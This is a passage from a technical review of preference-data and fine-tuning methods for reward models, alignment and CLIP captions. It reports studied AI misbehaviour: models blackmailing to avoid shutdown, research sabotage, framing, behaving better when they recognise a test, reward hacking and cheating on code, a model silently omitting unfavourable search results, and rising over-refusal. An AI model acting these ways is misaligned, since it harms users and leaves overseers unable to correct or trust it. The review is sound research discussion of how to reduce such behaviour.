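The researchers tested this on 161,000 pairs from Helpful-Harmless and 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries from TL;DR. People labelled about 9,700 pairs (6%) in the first dataset and 6,500 (7%) in the second. On Helpful-Harmless, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

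They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often, in per cent, a language-model judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model. The random version used the same number of human labels as RLTHF.

| Labels used for DPO | Helpful-Harmless | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
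| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels on every pair, partly reversed | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| Original human labels on every pair | 51.0 | 59.4 |

Targeted human labels beat the same number of random ones, and even beat human labels on every pair. But the "human" labels came from the existing datasets, not from new annotation. The researchers first reversed 25% of them in Helpful-Harmless and 20% in TL;DR, wherever they conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels. This improved the DPO results, as the last two rows show, so many of the labels they reversed had probably been wrong. The reversals also mean that the correct answers in the test were partly a reward model's predictions, which should be easier for another reward model to reproduce. The saving could be smaller with real annotators, who make mistakes most often on the difficult pairs.

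Choosing the right pairs was not enough either. In a version that started from a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on Helpful-Harmless from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the researchers kept the targeted human labels but neither repeated them nor removed doubtful pairs, and 75.7% with no human labels at all. A few thousand correct labels had almost no effect when the wrong labels around them stayed in the training set.

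### Scale after curation

The strongest case for scale comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on nearly every popular public preference dataset, and one on all of them combined. The table compares these models with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model on seven reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single public dataset | 69.4 |
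| All public datasets combined | 68.9 |
| 26 million curated pairs | 85.8 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 88.6 |

Training on the combined public datasets gave a slightly worse result than training on the best one alone. A model trained on the same sort of data after curation beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. The last row suggests that many discarded pairs had the wrong label but useful responses. In a sample of pairs that the filter reversed, people agreed with the new label 92% of the time.

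Policies trained against the new reward model also perform better. After reinforcement learning against it, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of conversation and instruction-following, compared with 34.4 when trained against the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

A large curated dataset can fix a specific failure without targeting it. One benchmark includes difficult pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The company's earlier 8-billion-parameter model ranked 49.3% of these pairs correctly, the 70-billion-parameter one 54.0%, and the new one 86.5%. A developer worried about style bias might therefore do better with clean general data than with pairs that target style.

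However, the curation itself was targeted. In its first stage, people checked a set of labels, and the researchers looked for pairs in that set that the current reward model ranked wrongly or with little confidence. For each one, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct ranking, the number retrieved is

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

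Each pair that the reward model ranked wrongly brought in eight similar pairs. A pair it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.6 brought in four, and one with a probability of 0.9 brought in one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage extended the process to tens of millions, using reward models from the first stage to decide which labels to keep, check again or reverse.

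Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking, but that checking accounted for much of the improvement. In an experiment on an early version of the data, the starting reward model scored 71.0. After eight rounds with human guidance, the filtered data raised the score to 79.0, compared with 74.2 when language models and the reward model did the filtering alone. Adding the reversed pairs raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of retrieving pairs near the reward model's errors from the benefit of better labels, so it is stronger evidence for human checking than for targeting.

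Training on about 290,000 of the early version's 16 million pairs was enough to overtake the 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that much of the data was unnecessary for beating earlier models. Adding more curated data still improved the results, though.

### Mismatched code as a negative

Even a reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs can perform poorly in a specialised domain. In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 to train a language model to write programs. This worked much worse than basing rewards on running each program on test cases. On a larger set of problems, training collapsed and responses grew far too long.

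The researchers then continued training that reward model on 52,574 pairs of programs. They collected the pairs by training a language model with reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests and saving its attempts. Programs that passed every test became the chosen responses, and those that failed any test became the rejected ones. The rejected programs are therefore real mistakes that a model made during training.

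For about 30% of the samples, the researchers added a second kind of negative, a program written for a different problem. Such a program may be well written and even correct for its own problem, so a reward model that judged code only by its general appearance might score it highly. A policy could then earn rewards with code unrelated to the problem it was given.

The ablation varied the share of mismatched negatives. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked good program scores above a randomly picked bad one.

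| Share of mismatched negatives | Average score of mismatched code | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.87 | 0.911 |
| 30% | −14.85 | 0.990 |
| 50% | −17.45 | 0.990 |

The benefit of adding mismatched code as negatives levels off at 30%, so a modest number is enough. But the test set also contains mismatched code, so the gain shows only that the reward model learned to score down the kind of negative it was trained on. Even without these negatives, mismatched code scored about 15 points below correct code on average, so most of it is an easy negative. The ablation measures only scores, not a policy trained against them, so it does not show that the mismatched code prevented any reward hacking.

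Stronger evidence supports the on-policy pairs. The table shows average scores on four programming benchmarks after training Qwen3-8B-Base with different rewards. The safeguards reject code with invalid syntax and ensure it always receives a lower reward than valid code.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 25.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 with safeguards | 32.0 |
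| CodeScaler with safeguards | 38.6 |
| Running the test cases | 37.0 |

With the same safeguards, the extra training on code added 6.6 points. It did not reduce general ability. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.9% on code, from 80.6% to 83.0% on chat and from 75.0% to 79.9% on mathematics, while safety changed by no more than 0.1 points. The incorrect programs that CodeScaler ranked first were on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first, and it tended to score short correct answers too low. These errors are obvious candidates for the next round of targeted pairs.

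### Whether targeting replaces scale

On this evidence, targeting makes scale more useful but does not replace it, because narrow datasets alone make poor general reward models. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on all the public datasets combined scored 68.9. A model trained only on the bug-injected Code-Preference-Pairs scored 61.6, and one trained only on OffsetBias, a small set built to correct biases in judging, scored 57.9. REFORM and Adv-RM avoid this problem by retraining on the general data along with the failures.

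CodeScaler is a partial exception, because it improved an existing reward model by training on code pairs alone, the approach that ruined REFORM's reward model. How the researchers picked the pairs may explain the difference. CodeScaler's pairs are ordinary attempts at problems, and the reward model probably ranked many of them correctly already, whereas REFORM's pairs all contradict the reward model's current scores. CodeScaler also started from a model that had learned from 26 million pairs. Its 52,574 new pairs are about 0.2% of that number, yet they turned a reward model that failed at training code-writing models into one that trained them better than running the tests did.

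None of these studies compared targeted pairs with additional clean general pairs at the same budget. The results still suggest that a developer with a large dataset should fix the labels first, then look for what the reward model still gets wrong. RLTHF's targeted labels achieved almost nothing until the doubtful pairs around them were removed, and Skywork's 26 million clean pairs still left a gap in code that more general data had not closed.

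## Training on the failure itself versus broader examples

Fixing a known failure does not always fix its cause. If a captioning model mentions frisbees that aren't in the photograph because it relies on context instead of the image, training it on preference pairs about frisbees may not stop it from mentioning nonexistent remote controls in living rooms. Most of the recent evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on documents, with very little from preference pairs.

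Supervised fine-tuning experiments can't show how much a targeted negative adds, because their training data has no rejected responses. Their data about a failure consists of examples in which the model is tempted but behaves well. These experiments are still relevant to choosing which situations the prompts should cover, which anyone building preference pairs also has to do.

### Teaching Claude Why

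In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the follow-up research.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AIs. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI a name other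 than Claude.

They first tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not act unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at evaluating such situations.

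For the next version, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt while generating the responses, such as to weigh the role of AI agents carefully and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. The model still declined the temptation, but it more often discussed its values and obligations when explaining why. Training on the best set of these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

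In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The response discusses the risks and suggests different rules for different actions, but leaves the decision to the people responsible. The approximate results were as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
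|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 |
| Model declines the temptation | 30 | 15 |
| Model declines and explains its reasons | 29 | 3 |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | 85 | 1 |
| Model advises users in ethical dilemmas | 3 | 1 |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot set with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, but the change of scenario does not explain the whole reduction. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, little better than with no training. The honeypot data reached 3% without such a step, though with about ten times as many tokens. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would show how much of the reduction came from better responses, but the researchers report no such test. The large effect of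 rewriting fits Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the quality of the chosen response.

The case for broader data depends more on a second measurement. Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, in which one model probes another for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypots. Training on honeypots similar to the first test had improved results on that test without a matching improvement elsewhere.

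This suggests a risk in preference pairs that contrast blackmail only with a bare refusal. Such a pair marks blackmail as wrong but gives no reason that would also apply to sabotage or forged records. A developer could include the reasons in the chosen response, although none of these experiments tested that with DPO. Pairing a reasoned refusal with a bare one would be riskier, since Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals can make refusals in general less likely.

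### Why training near the test weakens the test

A test of blackmail is useful mainly as evidence about situations that nobody has tested. Suppose a model with sound general behaviour passes the test 90% of the time and a model without it passes 5% of the time. If the two kinds of model are equally common, a pass raises the probability of sound behaviour from 50% to 95%. Now suppose training on similar scenarios raises the unsound models' pass rate to 80%. A pass then raises the probability only to 53%, even though the average score has gone up.

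Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes one possible reason. Internal features linked to fake or suspicious content were more active on honeypot prompts in the final version than in an early one. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs that a scenario was a test, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but never above the level of Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so recognising tests accounted for only part of the improvement.

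For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced the honeypot-like training with conversations about users' dilemmas. Suppressing the signs of a test then increased misbehaviour only slightly. But by the end of training the model mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 had, so the change solved only part of the problem. Anthropic no longer relies on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as its main evidence about this risk.

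Identical scores can therefore deserve different levels of trust. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test, but its successors were not, so their scores are more trustworthy.

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak, which they consider sensible to train on directly. The developer cares about that jailbreak for its own sake, so the test does not have to show how the model behaves more broadly. The test still needs new wordings of the jailbreak, because the model may have learned only the training prompts.

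### Rewarding good behaviour in general

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues took a broader approach from the start in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, education and law. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good response. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data. They also trained a baseline model with the same compute on the usual data alone.

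The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health tests that other researchers had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Thirty of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant.

A second experiment limited the added conversations to health. The resulting model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. One of these tests consists of coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, even though the added data contained no coding problems. Data confined to one subject can therefore have broad effects if it rewards behaviour that matters in other subjects too.

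Rewarding the traits was essential. It improved results on seven of ten representative tests, whereas none improved significantly when the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. When building preference pairs, well-chosen prompts may therefore achieve little if the labels reward only general quality.

Some of the improvement came with extra caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is often right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats, where it usually is not. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered. On tests built from real user conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for all tests.

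The model also seemed harder to corrupt. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its scores on three general alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. This comparison can't show that the traits made the difference, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

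The researchers also did not train a model on the same amount of data about cheating at code, so their results show that broad training can reduce specific failures, but not that it reduces them more than targeted training would. Some tests may also depend on the same habits as the training, since truthfulness in health conversations and honesty about code may have a common source. The researchers consider this possibility part of their hypothesis.

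### Documents that explain the behaviour

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one lesson, just as rejected frisbee captions do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity before fine-tuning. They added a stage after pretraining, called midtraining, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about a written specification of its intended behaviour.

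In one demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on documents that explained cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on chats that expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

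The researchers then wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting goals. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They fine-tuned the models on short conversations, then tested them by putting them in charge of company email. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, as a percentage.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68 | 54 |
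| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

This intervention was also targeted, but it addressed the suspected cause of the failure rather than scenarios resembling the test. It also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach a given result. That figure excludes the 41 million tokens of documents, so it overstates the reduction in total data. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour without the documents. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the researchers added that these tests used instruction-trained models, whereas the method normally starts from a base model.

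Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that gave reasons for the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons did more to keep models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

A larger experiment found much less benefit from documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs chose the aligned action. Another trained on the same number of documents about AIs that misbehaved, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training in mathematics, code and related questions,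 but no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. In more realistic chats, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the version trained on documents about bad AIs both scored at least as well as the version without documents. The two mostly scored about the same, though the one trained on bad AIs scored higher on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model.

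Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their tests, the benefit of constitutional documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. Either of two differences could explain the conflict with OpenAI's results. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. Anthropic's documents also described the intended character of the model itself, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs in set scenarios.

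Later training can erase such effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of their value documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. A developer who uses documents to fix a cause should therefore repeat the tests after all training is complete.

### Adding a rejected response

One of these projects did try preference pairs. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic chats that showed desired traits. The model improved on all four safety tests, each of which differed from the training chats in some important way. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's general abilities.

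The researchers then gave each prompt a rejected response, which the model wrote without the instruction to show the trait. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected responses extremely improbable, so they switched to Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues designed to prevent this. The results were sometimes slightly better than those of supervised fine-tuning, but the training was harder to keep stable. The researchers concluded that the method was not worth the trouble.

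This counts against adding a rejected response by default, but only weakly against targeted negatives, because the rejected responses lacked a desired trait and many may have been acceptable answers with no serious failure.

Examples of good behaviour can also lead a model to overuse that behaviour. In an early attempt, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote chats in which the model asked users to clarify vague requests. The trained model then asked users to clarify everything, even "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but too many of them called for the same response. Clear questions with direct answers would have served as counterexamples. The synthetic data also covered too few kinds of request, a related problem that mixing in ordinary chat data helped with.

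### Telling a local failure from a symptom

A failure is local if its cause affects only a narrow set of cases, and a symptom if the same cause also produces failures that look different. For example, suppose two image-captioning models both mention nonexistent frisbees when describing photos of lawns, and both are trained on the same preference pairs about frisbees. The hypothetical numbers below show the percentage of captions with each error.

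| Error | Local: before | Local: after | Symptom: before | Symptom: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee on a lawn | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Remote control in a living room | 2 | 2 | 28 | 27 |
| Green banana described as yellow | 3 | 3 | 25 | 24 |

The two repairs look equally good on the frisbee test, but the other tests show that the second captioner still guesses from context. A developer can run these other tests before any training by changing the objects, setting and wording while keeping whatever seems to cause the failure. If the error appears only with frisbees, pairs about frisbees are a reasonable fix.

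A developer can test the suspected cause more directly by training on data that addresses it but looks as little like the failure as possible. If the failure becomes rarer, as it did when Claude was trained on advice to users, the cause is probably broad. A null result is harder to interpret, because the failure may be local or the data too weak.

The developer can also remove the suspected cause and train again. Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that sympathetic opening sentences led their model to endorse the delusions of simulated therapy clients. They removed chats with such openings from the data and retrained. The retrained model endorsed delusions about as often as before. This is weak evidence against their suspicion, because the share of sympathetic openings fell only from 26% to 20%.

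A failure that looks broad can have a narrow cause. While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave it fake search results reporting that the company had closed a safety research team amid a scandal. The model left this out of its summary for the user, which looked like dishonesty in Anthropic's favour. Researchers traced the omission to training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model retrieves. That training had taught the model to ignore suspicious search results without mentioning them.

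Two findings supported this diagnosis. Internal features linked to ignoring prompt injections were active when the model wrote its summary, and the model had silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. Features linked to concealment were active too, so the habit could still have spread. The prompt-injection data is the natural place to fix it, for example by adding pairs in which the chosen response tells the user about the suspicious text.

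Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between different alignment tests. That is more than chance would produce but far too little to predict one failure from another, so developers should not assume that most failures have a common source.

The tests should also vary the context, because a model can behave well in general and badly under one condition. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples to harmful training data can teach a model to behave badly only under a particular condition, even when the harmful data has little effect alone. A developer using preference pairs can check for both problems by training on a few hundred pairs about one version of the failure, then testing other versions and contexts before paying for more pairs.

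## How hard negatives make a model reject correct answers

A preference pair marks one response as wrong for one prompt, but the model may learn that a phrase or format is wrong everywhere. For example, it may learn from rejected captions to avoid the word "frisbee". This is more likely to matter with hard negatives because they share most of their content with good responses, so what the model learns to avoid will often appear in correct answers too.

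### When every altered caption is wrong

CLIP, the model that scores how well a caption fits an image, often misses small wording changes that alter the meaning. Several groups tried to fix this by fine-tuning CLIP on captions they had altered to make them false. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the resulting models could also recognise altered captions that were still true. The table shows three models' scores for one photograph of brown grass.

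| Caption | True? | CLIP | Trained on false alterations | Trained on true and false alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass | Yes | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass | No | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass | Yes | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

For an image of brown grass, CLIP wrongly scores the caption "blue grass" above "brown grass". Training with falsely altered captions as negatives corrects that order, which would pass older tests. But it also makes the model score "chestnut grass", another correct caption, below "blue grass".

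Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Every altered caption in the data is false, so a model can lower its loss by detecting that a caption was altered instead of checking it against the picture. To illustrate, suppose a caption's score rises by $a$ if it fits the picture and falls by $e$ if it looks altered, and training can adjust both numbers.

| Caption | Score | Lead over "blue grass" |
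|---|---|---|
| brown grass | $a$ | $a+e$ |
| chestnut grass | $a-e$ | $a$ |
| blue grass | $-e$ | |

The lead of "brown grass" over "blue grass" is $a + e$, so when training on that pair, raising $e$ lowers the loss as much as raising $a$. But a larger $e$ doesn't increase the lead of "chestnut grass" over "blue grass", and it pushes "chestnut grass" below "brown grass" although both are true. When training on a pair with "chestnut grass" preferred to "blue grass", only a larger $a$ lowers the loss, because both captions look altered and $e$ cancels. "Chestnut grass" never falls below "blue grass" in this simple model, but it does in the real scores, perhaps because "chestnut" is a rarer word for grass and looks more altered.

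### Testing true and false alterations together

To measure the problem, Kamath and colleagues assembled 112,382 altered captions, half false and half true. Some replace a word, changing "cutting board next to pan" to the true "cutting board near pan" or the false "cutting board far from pan". Others swap phrases, changing "the crouched cat and the open door" to the true "the open door and the crouched cat" or the false "the open cat and the crouched door". A model passes an example only if it scores both the original caption and its true alteration above the false one. People got 99% of a sample right.

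CLIP's accuracy was 12.9 points lower on this test than on the older kind, which leaves out the true alteration. The fine-tuned models' accuracy dropped by as much as 38.7 points. The new test is harder to pass by luck, which makes CLIP's drop less alarming. A model that scored captions at random would pass the older kind half of the time and the new one a third of the time, a drop of 16.7 points. The largest drop among the fine-tuned models was more than twice that.

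The largest drop came from DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on detailed captions and false alterations. The table shows the percentage of word-replacement examples on which each of four models scored the true captions above the false one. The synonym figures follow from the paper's published accuracy and inconsistency rates.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Synonym beats false caption | Both do |
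|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| CLIP, trained on false alterations | 73.9 | 58.5 | 55.7 |
| CLIP, trained on true and false alterations | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 |

DAC-LLM's success rate is 26 points higher than CLIP's with the original caption, but five points lower with the synonym, where it is no better than chance. Much of its apparent progress therefore came from recognising unaltered wording. DAC-LLM also gave true captions lower scores overall, with the average for original captions falling from 0.234 to 0.160. This matters because developers use these scores to filter training data from the web.

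The third model shows that false alterations do not always do this much damage. Kamath and colleagues trained it themselves with one false alteration per caption, and its success rate with synonyms rose slightly. On the swap examples, its success rate with the true alteration rose from 60.4% to 71.8%. The strongest evidence for over-correction therefore concerns replaced words and particular training recipes.

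### Adding alterations that keep the meaning

To fix this problem, Kamath and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 591,753 captions without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions, these true rewrites, and an equal number of false alterations. Compared with training on false alterations alone, the pass rate rose from 55.7% to 58.0% on replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% on swaps. The gains were small, and the model remained far below human performance. Its success rate with the original caption fell from 73.9% to 69.0%, plausibly because detecting that a caption had been altered no longer helped.

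Training on only true alterations does not work either. A model trained without false alterations passed only 49.8% of the replacement examples, because its training data had no examples in which an alteration mattered.

The repair also did not carry over well between kinds of edit.

| Kind of alteration in training | Replacement examples passed (%) | Swap examples passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements only | 59.0 | 55.6 |
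| Swaps only | 51.6 | 61.9 |
| Both | 58.0 | 61.1 |

A developer who teaches a model that synonyms are harmless therefore can't assume it will also accept a harmless change of word order.

Ordinary paraphrases were a poor substitute for small edits that preserve meaning. With paraphrases in its training data, SVLC, another fine-tuned version of CLIP, passed 45.0% of the replacement examples, up from 44.5% without them, and 45.4% of the swaps, down from 61.6%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that paraphrases differ too much from the original caption to show that a small change can leave the meaning intact.

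### Later evidence from vision-language models

A later benchmark, SugarCrepe++, showed a clearer loss. To pass an example with a picture of a dog chasing a cat, a model has to score both "The dog is chasing a cat" and "The cat is being chased by a dog" above "The cat is chasing a dog". *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that DAC-LLM passed 53.7% of the replacement examples, compared with 69.5% for CLIP. On the older SugarCrepe, which has no reworded true caption, the ranking was reversed, with DAC-LLM at 89.4% and CLIP at 80.0%.

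Peleg and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not rely on small edits. Their method, CLIC, joins two pictures side by side and makes a false caption by swapping a word between their descriptions. With one such negative per picture, the SugarCrepe++ replacement score was 68.7%, slightly below the 69.8% without the negative. Adding more true captions, including other sentences about the same two pictures, raised the score to 74.2%.

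This seems to conflict with the poor results for paraphrases. One difference is that CLIC compares every true caption with the same false one, whereas DAC gives each true caption its own false version. Comparing a correct alternative directly with the error may matter more than keeping its wording close to the original. The extra captions lowered accuracy at finding the right caption for a picture from 73.9% to 61.3%. Alternating with ordinary CLIP training raised it to 75.9%.

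Training on altered captions may also do little to help a model with altered images. In *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark that includes edited images, a CLIP model fine-tuned on captions with swapped phrases scored 7.0%, while an ordinary CLIP model scored 7.8%. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison shows only that the training brought no large benefit.

For models that generate text, the evidence is mixed. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "left" or "right". The words "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong options, so the model could have learned to reject them. Yet its accuracy on questions about above and below in an independent benchmark rose from 65.4% to 78.8%. But both options in those questions were vertical, so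 a general bias against both words would not have affected the choice.

Chodavarapu's own test mixes vertical and horizontal options, and accuracy on its vertical questions fell from 46.3% to 41.5%. Rejecting the two words would produce such a fall, but the difference is only about two questions out of 41. Another model, LLaVA-1.5, developed the opposite fault after training on the full set of questions. On a test where half of the objects were present, it answered yes 62% of the time when asked whether an object was in a picture, up from 43%. Training on the correct answers alone had nearly the same effect, so the negatives were not the main cause.

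### Near misses that suit another prompt

Text models can over-correct in the same way when a response fails only part of an instruction. Suppose a user asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes a good answer with three. An ordinary preference pair trains the model to prefer a corrected version. The original answer would be right for a user who asked for three bullet points, but the pair doesn't include that case. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, making the answer less likely for the first user can also make it less likely for the second.

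Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, used DPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,443 pairs in which near misses appeared only as rejected responses. They then compared the two responses in each of 146 held-out pairs under two prompts. The margin favoured the corrected response 99.3% of the time under the original prompt, but favoured the near miss only 6.8% of the time under a prompt that the near miss satisfied.

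The margin measures change from the reference model, so 6.8% means that training had shifted the model's preference the wrong way in about 93% of the cases, not that 6.8% of its answers were correct. The shift was mostly about form rather than topic. On a wider set of held-out pairs, the trained model had to rank near misses under prompts that suited them. It ranked only 2.2% correctly when the near miss had the wrong format for another prompt, and 5.4% when it had the wrong required words. It ranked 60% correctly when the near miss was about a different topic, but there were only ten such cases.

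The next table shows how the trained models performed when they wrote their own responses. The conversation scores are averages over eight languages. All rows except the last are percentages.

| Test | Before DPO | Near misses only rejected | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 33.63 | 34.39 | 35.46 |
| Conversation, first turn | 85.72 | 87.21 | 87.93 |
| Conversation, second turn | 78.07 | 75.78 | 79.15 |
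| Conversation, third turn | 69.45 | 66.14 | 70.48 |
| Airline service with tools (tau-bench) | 36.00 | 30.00 | 36.00 |
| Retail service with tools (tau2-bench) | 43.75 | 36.61 | 43.75 |
| Average length on IFBench, in tokens | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

The model trained without reverse pairs improved slightly on tests of single instructions, which resemble its training data, but got worse in later turns and in tool use. Its answers also became 3.7 times as long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may write longer answers to cover more constraints. By the end of training, it also gave the corrected responses a lower probability than at the start, an effect called likelihood displacement.

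### Building the reverse pairs

The method in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, BPS for short, adds a second pair with the same two responses and the opposite label. The new pair has a different prompt, one that the near miss satisfies. The construction has five steps:

1. Qwen writes three responses to each of 2,000 prompts whose requirements can be checked one by one. Of the 6,000 responses, 2,428 met at least half of the requirements but not all.
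2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, gives a hint about what went wrong, and Qwen corrects its own response. Only corrections that meet every requirement count, which left 1,443 ordinary pairs.
3. Gemini summarises what the near miss did achieve and judges whether it would be a good answer to some other honest request.
4. If so, Gemini writes that request as a new prompt, without quoting the response or asking the model to copy it.
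5. A separate check confirms that the near miss fully satisfies the new prompt and that the corrected response is clearly worse under it. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

The new prompt must describe what the near miss does. In the bullet-point example, it has to specify three bullet points. If it only dropped the request for two, both responses would be acceptable and there would be no reason to prefer either.

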